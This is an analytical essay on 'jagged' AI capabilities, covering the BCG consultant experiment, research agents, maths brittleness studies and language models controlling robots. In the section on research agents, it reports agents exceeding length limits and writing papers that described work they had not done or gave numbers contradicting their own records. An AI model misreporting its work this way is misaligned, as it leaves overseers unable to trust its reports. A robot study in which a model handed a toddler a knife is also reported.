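The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential.

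| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence rating | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made the consultants better at the shoe tasks and about 25% faster. On the brand case, it made their answers more coherent but more often wrong. The GPT-4 users with training did worst, though the difference between them and those without it is small enough to be chance. All the consultants knew this kind of work well, yet many relied on GPT-4 for the brand case, where it misled them.

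However, the brand case was not typical consulting work, since Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed it so that GPT-4 would go wrong without close guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Mollick recalled in the blog post *centaurs and cyborgs* that such a task was hard to devise because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 had serious weaknesses on tasks similar to those it did well, but it doesn't show how many such weaknesses there were.

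### From simple errors to poor judgment

Current models handle much messier material. Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business, and it screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations.

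In one example, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in Fable's research, but called its first version of the website "accurate and joyless". The next version was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each fault within minutes of a complaint but identified none of them unprompted. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, a difference in taste or a vague request.

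In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a different gap, "a growing chasm" between tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. They focus mainly on whether AI can automate AI research, because most tests of this use verifiable tasks.

Their evidence includes an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The experimenters took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

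The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had proposed ideas much like the human researchers', then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and exceeded explicit length limits. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

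Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 show a similar contrast in the sciences. *REE* (Xuan 2026) gave agents 100 research problems, each with a working solution to improve within 12 hours and a score to measure the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) used unpublished ideas for follow-up research from scientists at US national laboratories, who also supplied conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

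Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. But these results are better evidence that a chasm exists than that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to measure performance on both kinds of task repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues had only begun to measure the open-ended kind, using older models than the two that did so well on Xuan's problems. Their graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. In Welleck's test, an agent failed if it missed even one condition.

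Models also have weaknesses on tasks that are easy to verify. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results from OpenAI in which agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models. Programs are among the easiest things to check, so verifiability can't be the only thing that determines how well models perform.

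Few people could write a publishable paper in six days, so the rejections don't show that these agents fall below the human range. The smaller failures count more against them, because a competent research assistant would normally keep to a page limit, use the available budget and report only experiments that took place.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests why the gaps occur where they do. Some brain functions, such as monitoring one's own thinking and switching to a new approach, strongly affect behavior but are hard to infer from it. For example, a published paper presents the method that worked but rarely mentions when or why its author abandoned others, so a model learns little from it about when to give up. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the agents' difficulty in abandoning dead ends. If it is right, the gaps come from omissions in the training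 data, and better data could fill them.

### New names, new numbers and small kiwis

The best-known test of brittleness uses school mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The resulting 5,000 problems require the same steps as the originals. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suspected that models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

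They also added remarks that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as did the much weaker Llama3-8B. Such remarks lowered the scores of all the leading models tested, in one case by more than 65%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, helped some models but not others.

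The result on names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. A model that finds one problem hard will probably find all 50 versions of it hard, so the versions are not independent evidence. When the analysis accounted for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of the eight. With only 100 original problems, the test could have missed a small drop in the other models.

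Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant remarks, but *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests both distractions and rewording, using the same 100 original problems. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when problems contained distracting material. The stronger models also mostly handled changes in wording and format. This kind of brittleness has therefore decreased a great deal on school mathematics.

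Some models still fail on altered versions of harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes 13 ways of altering problems from a high-school mathematics competition, including distortions of the syntax and visual encodings of the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The accuracy of open models such as Qwen3 dropped to zero on some of the distortions, although all the models did fairly well when the alteration only substituted words. Because accuracy fell much less for Opus 4.6's closest rivals, its large drop is probably due to something particular to that model, such as how it handles garbled text, rather than a limit on all language models. People would presumably also find garbled problems harder.

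### Unlikely sentences and long puzzles

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. They tested this prediction with a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. Someone who had learned the rule would do about equally well on both.

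McCoy and colleagues meant this partly as criticism, but they also thought it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word could decode such messages at all. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. A model with tools could now avoid the problem by writing a short decoding program, which would work equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, but that would not show whether the network itself is still biased toward likely answers.

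The researchers at Apple behind *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead kept the rules of a puzzle the same and made it longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *N* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks:

1. Move the top *N* − 1 disks to the spare peg, by this same method.
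2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the *N* − 1 disks on top of it, again by this method.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Models that reason at length began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, they made their first wrong move at around the 40th. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them.

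The study drew quick replies. Some of its other puzzles, about crossing a river by boat, were impossible to solve. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objects that a long list of moves tests mechanical execution more than problem-solving. In a preliminary trial, several leading models of the time were asked for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models had the general method, though perhaps only because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Apple's researchers rejected a different explanation, that the models had reached their limit on output length, because the errors came long before that point.

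Occasional slips could explain much of the collapse. If a solver gets each move right 99% of the time, the chance of completing 255 moves without an error is 8%. With 99.9% accuracy the chance is 77%, but it falls to 36% for ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. A person who fully understood the method might fail in the same way if they had to recite the moves without seeing the disks. There don't seem to be published results on this puzzle for the leading models of 2026 either. Those models would probably write a program to solve it, as GPT-6 Astra did to plan its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

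### Is a model a patchwork of learned tasks?

Skeptics think that such failures show what lies behind a model's successes. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who understands a kind of problem can ignore details that don't affect the answer.
2. Language models sometimes fail when only such details change.
3. In those cases, their success on the original problem depended on the details, probably because the training data contained similar problems.
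4. A model's apparent breadth is therefore a patchwork of learned tasks, with holes between the patches.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. She gives the example of a 2018 network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, but partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. It would have failed in a clinic that photographed every lesion with a ruler. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

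Mitchell's contrast between models and people needs qualifying, because models that do well on one test usually do well on similar ones. But that pattern comes from comparing models with each other, and a model can rank high on both tests while failing odd questions in each. The inference from a few failures to a patchwork of narrow skills is weaker, because how narrow a skill is depends on how many altered problems the model fails. A model that loses 3% of its accuracy on those problems has kept nearly all of the skill, far more than one that loses 65%.

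People also fail when irrelevant details change. French researchers told young pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. Adults fail in a similar way on a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people don't see that they must turn over A and 7 to check the rule. They do far better on the same logical problem when the cards describe customers in a bar and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18.

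Some psychologists concluded from results like these that human reasoning is itself a set of special-purpose mechanisms. Kelly would agree, so human lapses don't refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth. They show only that an occasional failure of this kind is no reason to call models less general than people.

A second reply is that the failures keep changing. In 2024 leading models wrongly subtracted small kiwis from a total, and by 2026 critics were complaining about models' taste and research judgment. If skeptics attribute every success to the training data and every failure to gaps in it, no result can count against their theory, especially since outsiders can't inspect the data. To be useful, the theory has to predict which problems the next model will fail. McCoy and colleagues did predict that models would do worse when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text,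 which makes their work better evidence for the skeptics than a collection of strange mistakes.

Skeptics can answer that the failures shift to new problems because developers fix the old ones. The kiwi problem has been public since October 2024, so later models may have trained on it, on articles about it, or on thousands of similar exercises. If so, a correct answer shows only that developers have fixed one weakness. Such training may well explain some of the improvement. But publishing a type of problem is not enough to make models solve it, since researchers had published a benchmark with irrelevant sentences in 2023 and the models of 2024 still got the kiwi problem wrong.

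Patching is also hard to distinguish from teaching. A teacher who sees pupils using every number in a problem will give them exercises with numbers they don't need, and nobody thinks less of the pupils for learning from them. What matters is whether the lesson carries over to tricks that the exercises didn't include. The two views make different predictions about this:

| Test | A patchwork of learned tasks | General skills with occasional lapses |
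|---|---|---|
| New kinds of alteration, invented after training | Each generation of models fails about as badly as the last | The drops shrink with each generation |
| Familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty | Much better scores on familiar ones | Similar scores |
| Relatives of a failure that developers have fixed | Little improvement | Improvement there too |
| Repeated attempts at a failed problem | The same mistake each time | Varying mistakes, which the model often catches when it checks |

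The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely sentences fits the view that models have a patchwork of habits, but GPT-4 is more than three years old. The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on distorted competition problems fit the view that models have general skills, provided that their developers had not trained them on similar distortions. To test the two views, researchers could invent new alterations, keep them secret until after a model's release, and give the same problems to people. They would have to test different fields separately, because a model could have a general skill in mathematics but only a patchwork of habits for judging its own research.

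## Skill in games, simulations and robots

A person could take nearly every test described so far at a desk. But people can also load an unfamiliar dishwasher, lift a box onto a shelf and catch a cup as it falls. If general intelligence includes such skills, a model that can only read and write lacks a large part of it, however many subjects it covers. Several teams have therefore tried to get one network to handle both language and physical tasks.

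### Movements as tokens

A transformer processes sequences of tokens, and a token doesn't have to represent a piece of a word. In 2022 DeepMind built Gato, a single network that could chat, describe photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, explain how they converted all of this into one kind of sequence:

1. Each word or piece of a word becomes a whole number from 0 to 31,999.
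2. The software cuts an image into square patches, 16 pixels on each side, and puts them in reading order.
3. A button press in a game is already a whole number.
4. For a continuous quantity, such as the turning force at a robot's joint, the software rescales the value to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal steps, and numbers the steps from 32,000.

A rescaled force of 0.3 falls in the 666th step, so it becomes token 32,665.

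Gato controls the arm much as a language model writes text. It receives the camera images and the arm's position, then predicts the tokens of the next movement one at a time. The software turns those tokens into a movement, adds the new camera images to the sequence, and runs the network again. During training, a badly predicted movement received the same penalty, −log *p*, as a badly predicted word.

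DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks, mostly in games and simulated worlds, where it learned to imitate recordings of specialized programs. On more than 450 tasks, it scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games, but a version trained only on Atari beat people at 44. The specialists that supplied the Atari recordings also outperformed Gato. This fits Kelly's description of a machine that does many things passably, but each one worse than a specialist.

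Gato was also limited to tasks its designers had chosen. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that Gato needed further training for each new task because its input was too short for it to learn from a few examples in the prompt. Reed and colleagues also kept the network to about 1.2 billion weights, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, so that it could send the robot arm the 20 commands a second it needed.

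A later robot system came closer to matching specialist programs. *RoboCat* (2023) compares one network with programs that had each trained on a single task. On most of the simulated building tasks, the network performed at most 10% worse than these specialists, even though it received only camera images and they received the objects' exact positions. On real robots, where both had the same information, the network outperformed the programs that had produced its training data.

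Virtual worlds are a natural place to test such systems because mistakes there cause no physical damage. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to control a character in three-dimensional video games. It sees only the screen and follows instructions, including in some games it was not trained on. DeepMind reported that its performance was much closer to that of human players than the first SIMA's, but still below it.

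### What robots gain from the web

In 2023 Google's researchers built robot systems on models already trained on large amounts of web data. PaLM-E fed camera images and other sensor readings into a large language model, which wrote plans for a robot. RT-2 also produced the robot's movements. Google reported that RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot recordings. The same year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Laboratories with little data of their own got better results from a network trained on the whole pool than from their own systems.

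Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models. Such a model starts from a network already trained on images and text, then learns to control robots from large sets of robot data (*JustRUA*, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025) made learning across different robot bodies a main feature of Gemini Robotics 1.5. Ten months later, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described a version that controls a humanoid from feet to fingertips. A smaller version adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples.

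*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a more controlled test of transfer. Researchers trained a model by trial and error on three sets of simulated tasks, then tested it on a fourth set that it had not practiced. The model succeeded in 39.0% of attempts at the fourth set, up from 0.4% before training. Direct practice on the fourth set could hardly have started this improvement, because the original model succeeded too rarely to receive much reward.

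They also changed both the simulator and the robot. Success at picking up objects rose from 10.7% to 39.9%, but success at aligning blocks rose only from 13.0% to 17.0%. Perhaps picking things up is part of nearly every task in the training sets, while precise alignment is not.

Most robot systems still fail more often than they succeed at tasks new to them. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns from videos of people. The model succeeded 47% of the time on seven simulated tasks that no robot had demonstrated to it, compared with 17% and 11% for the two competing systems. On a different set of 120 simulated tasks, π0.5, a well-known model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded 28% of the time.

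Robot training can also leave a model poor at using knowledge. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports tests of π0.5 on a real robot. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials when the instruction named the object, as in putting a computer mouse on a plate. When the instruction described the mouse as the thing that controls a cursor, it failed all five times. It also failed every time it had to choose the biggest object or the odd one out. Pigey, the paper's own system, succeeded in all 60 of these trials, so the robot was capable of the tasks. π0.5 could perform the movement but couldn't work out which movement was needed.

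### Language models at the controls

Engineers used to deal with this weakness by dividing the work, so that a language model planned and a robot model moved the arms. In the autumn of 2026, several teams gave the whole job to a general-purpose model. *VICTR* (2026) describes one such arrangement with GPT-6 Astra:

1. Astra receives the instruction, images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and the positions of its arms.
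2. It reasons about what it sees and writes commands for the next one to three seconds of movement.
3. The software carries out the commands and sends Astra new images.

The researchers concluded that Astra planned well, but that models built for robots were still better at the physical execution.

Other teams measured how often this approach works. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, used 16 kinds of simulated task that require the robot to remember something, such as what happened earlier or where an object was. *OpenRUA* (2026) tested an agent on simulated household tasks, including kinds that appear in the benchmark's training data and kinds that don't.

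Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put nine models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practiced a task five times and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then faced ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, includes results on real robots in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

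| Study | Tasks | Controller | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedlicki and colleagues | Simulated memory tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 92.1% |
| Jedlicki and colleagues | The same | People | 90.5% |
| *OpenRUA* | Simulated household tasks, familiar kinds | Language-model agent | 26.3% |
| *OpenRUA* | Simulated household tasks, new kinds | Language-model agent | 28.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | Ten humanoid tasks in new scenes | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
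| Artificial Analysis | The same | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43% |
| Playground | The hardest tasks on real robots | Best language model | About 10% |

The first two rows are less impressive than they look because the people used an interface that supplied ready-made skills, so their score mainly reflects memory and judgment rather than dexterity. Still, Astra had no training on this benchmark and produced every movement itself. When Astra only planned and a model trained on the benchmark carried out the movements, the success rate was lower, at 79.1%.

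The agent in *OpenRUA* scored low on household tasks, but no lower on new kinds of task than on familiar ones. A competing model that had learned its movements from demonstrations scored 21.3% on the familiar kinds and less on the new ones. The *OpenRUA* agent writes and corrects a control program during each attempt, so it depends less on having seen the task before.

The humanoid's results varied widely by task. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. The models did much worse at two chores that most adults can do without practice. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at loading the washing machine ended with any laundry inside.

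General-purpose models nevertheless rank first and second in Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. On this measure, Kelly's forecast about specialists no longer holds.

It is less clear whether this success is transfer. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Claude on a robot dog in June and attributed its progress to general improvements in the models rather than to special work on robotics. Language models mostly control robots by writing programs, so models that program better should also control robots better. Playground finds that they usually do, with a correlation of 0.81 between the programming and robot-control rankings of 21 models.

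But the newest leading models are far better with robots than their programming scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the trend on an index where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. Adjusting for a measure of the models' overall ability hardly changes this gap. Playground thinks companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots. If so, the recent jump fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each skill takes separate work. The earlier, slower progress fits better with transfer between skills.

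### Why a dishwasher is harder than a proof

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was much easier to make computers do well at checkers and intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that evolution adapted our ancestors' eyes, limbs and brains to the physical world over hundreds of millions of years, so movement feels effortless, while algebra is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

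In Project Fetch, two teams of Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts tried to program a robot dog in 2025. On the four tasks that both teams completed, the team with an older Claude model took 181 minutes and the team without Claude took 361. Claude Opus 4.7, later working alone, needed less than ten. But it couldn't write a program that made the dog push a beach ball gently back to its starting point. People using a controller managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct its path. Neither team had managed to program it either, though a researcher with more robotics experience later did.

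A shortage of data is one cause of the lag. The web contains trillions of words but hardly any record of the forces that hands apply. Gato's general training data contained about 15,700 recordings of block stacking on the real arm, each 20 seconds long, or 87 hours in all. Simulators can supply far more practice, but they reproduce friction and soft materials imperfectly. General-purpose models may help without controlling a robot directly. *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*, a November 2026 article in Chinese by the journalist Yi Yuqin, describes how Google uses Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated practice scenes from camera images and to diagnose robots' failures from video.

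Speed is another problem. A writer can pause for a minute between sentences, but a cup that slips from a robot's gripper one meter above the floor lands in less than half a second. A model that plans one to three seconds of movement at a time may not process another image until the cup has broken. The models with the most knowledge are slow, and Gato, which was fast enough to react, was too small to store much knowledge.

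Physical skill also depends on touch. Yi points out that even if a model can specify exactly how to pick up a cup, it must still manage the contact between fingers and cup, control the grip and respond if the cup slides. A ribbon changes shape as a robot ties it, so the robot has to keep adjusting its force.

Models built for robots are improving at physical tasks. Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised the success rate for picking up pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%, and for untying a bow from zero to 70%. The technology site 智东西 (2026) reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* that the success rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from zero to 52%.

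Physical work demands great reliability because mistakes such as breaking a plate often can't be undone, whereas programming mistakes usually can. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Germany and Hungary, a humanoid using Google's models sorted car parts with a success rate of 96%. If each part is an independent try, the chance of sorting 20 in a row without a mistake is 44%. Google has not published the number of trials, how long the robot worked or how often people had to step in. It used one model to follow the overall workflow and another to move the arms and hands, a division of labor close to the "societies of mind" that Kelly expected.

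The lag therefore depends heavily on the task. In simulation, where slow responses don't matter, the best models match people on some short tasks. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's analysis, each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115, mostly because only one attempt in ten succeeds. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs under $12. Parada says Google is still working toward human-level dexterity and that its robots need to move faster.

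Playground calculates that the best language model would complete nine in ten of those tasks within a year if the pace since September continued, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The pace since September covers only three months, which is a short period from which to forecast a year. Earlier forecasts about robots also give reason for caution. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

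### Does general intelligence need a body?

In their *Nature* article, Chen and colleagues argue that the lag has no bearing on whether models are generally intelligent. People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and they would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking could barely move and communicated through text and a synthetic voice, and nobody thought this made him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence". They regard the demand for a body, which people make only of AI, as a bias toward humans.

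Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that the alien and the brain in the vat may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, which is the point in dispute. He adds that Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative throughout his life. He also says that experts who emphasize bodies don't usually mean human ones, since many of them consider some mollusks intelligent. Their view, as he understands it, is that a generally intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it.

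The last objection reasonably explains why bodies might matter, but it no longer excludes language models. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects the program is adapting to feedback, as is one that works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Hawking had full use of his body until early adulthood, so his case shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing motor skill, but not that a mind could acquire it without ever having moved.

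Other critics appeal to Chen and colleagues' own definition, which refers to human cognitive tasks. If controlling a hand is a cognitive task, as Daniel Story thinks, current models do poorly at a large group of them. If it isn't, the definition covers only part of what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that definitions limited to cognitive tasks leave out walking, and so aren't general. They cite Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

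The coffee test requires both knowing how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and being physically able to do it. Stephen Hawking would have failed it, but he could have told someone else where to look and what to do. The knowledge is hard to exclude from general intelligence, while the physical ability seems much easier to separate from it, as Chen and colleagues say.

If an intelligent system can lack physical skill, good results in text are weak evidence of how it will do with a robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Safe answers about toddlers and knives in text are of little use if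 the model doesn't recognize what its robot is holding. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so such errors would be rarer in ordinary use.

LeCun thinks the problem starts with how language models learn. In a debate reported by The Decoder, he said that a large model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone, roughly 10^14 bytes. (The article gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second, which would make the child's total about ten times higher.) Children learn within months that objects fall and that hidden things still exist. LeCun complained that no robot could yet clear a table or fill a dishwasher.

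LeCun also argues that predicting tokens can't work for the physical world, because a model can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary but not to every possible next frame of a video. Even a patch of 16 by 16 gray pixels, with 256 possible shades each, has about 10^616 possible values. Gato avoided this problem by predicting only words and actions, not camera images. LeCun wants systems that predict an abstract description of what will happen, without details such as exact pixels.

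A year later, the dishwasher results support LeCun's complaint. But current models also learn from images, so their performance no longer shows what a model can learn from *text alone*. They can walk a humanoid around new rooms and solve most of the memory tasks, which is more than one would expect if models learned nothing about the physical world from token prediction. This doesn't show that token prediction will ever be enough to get laundry done.

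Even if LeCun is right about token prediction, it limits only one way of building machines. A robot with the kind of world model he recommends might be as general as a person, so his argument about physical knowledge does not support the claim that general intelligence is a myth. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, make a different argument for that claim. They take Moravec's observation as evidence that humans are specialized, because most things we find easy helped our ancestors survive.

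The observation supports Kelly's view that minds have no single natural ranking, since a machine can surpass experts at physics and do worse than a child at putting away clothes. It doesn't show that people have a narrow range, because they can do both. A network that writes proofs and steers a humanoid, however clumsily, has begun to cover the same two areas. In Chen and colleagues' view, that clumsiness is irrelevant to whether the network is generally intelligent. If their critics are right, the network falls short of human generality by an amount that engineers can measure and reduce, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that general intelligence cannot exist.
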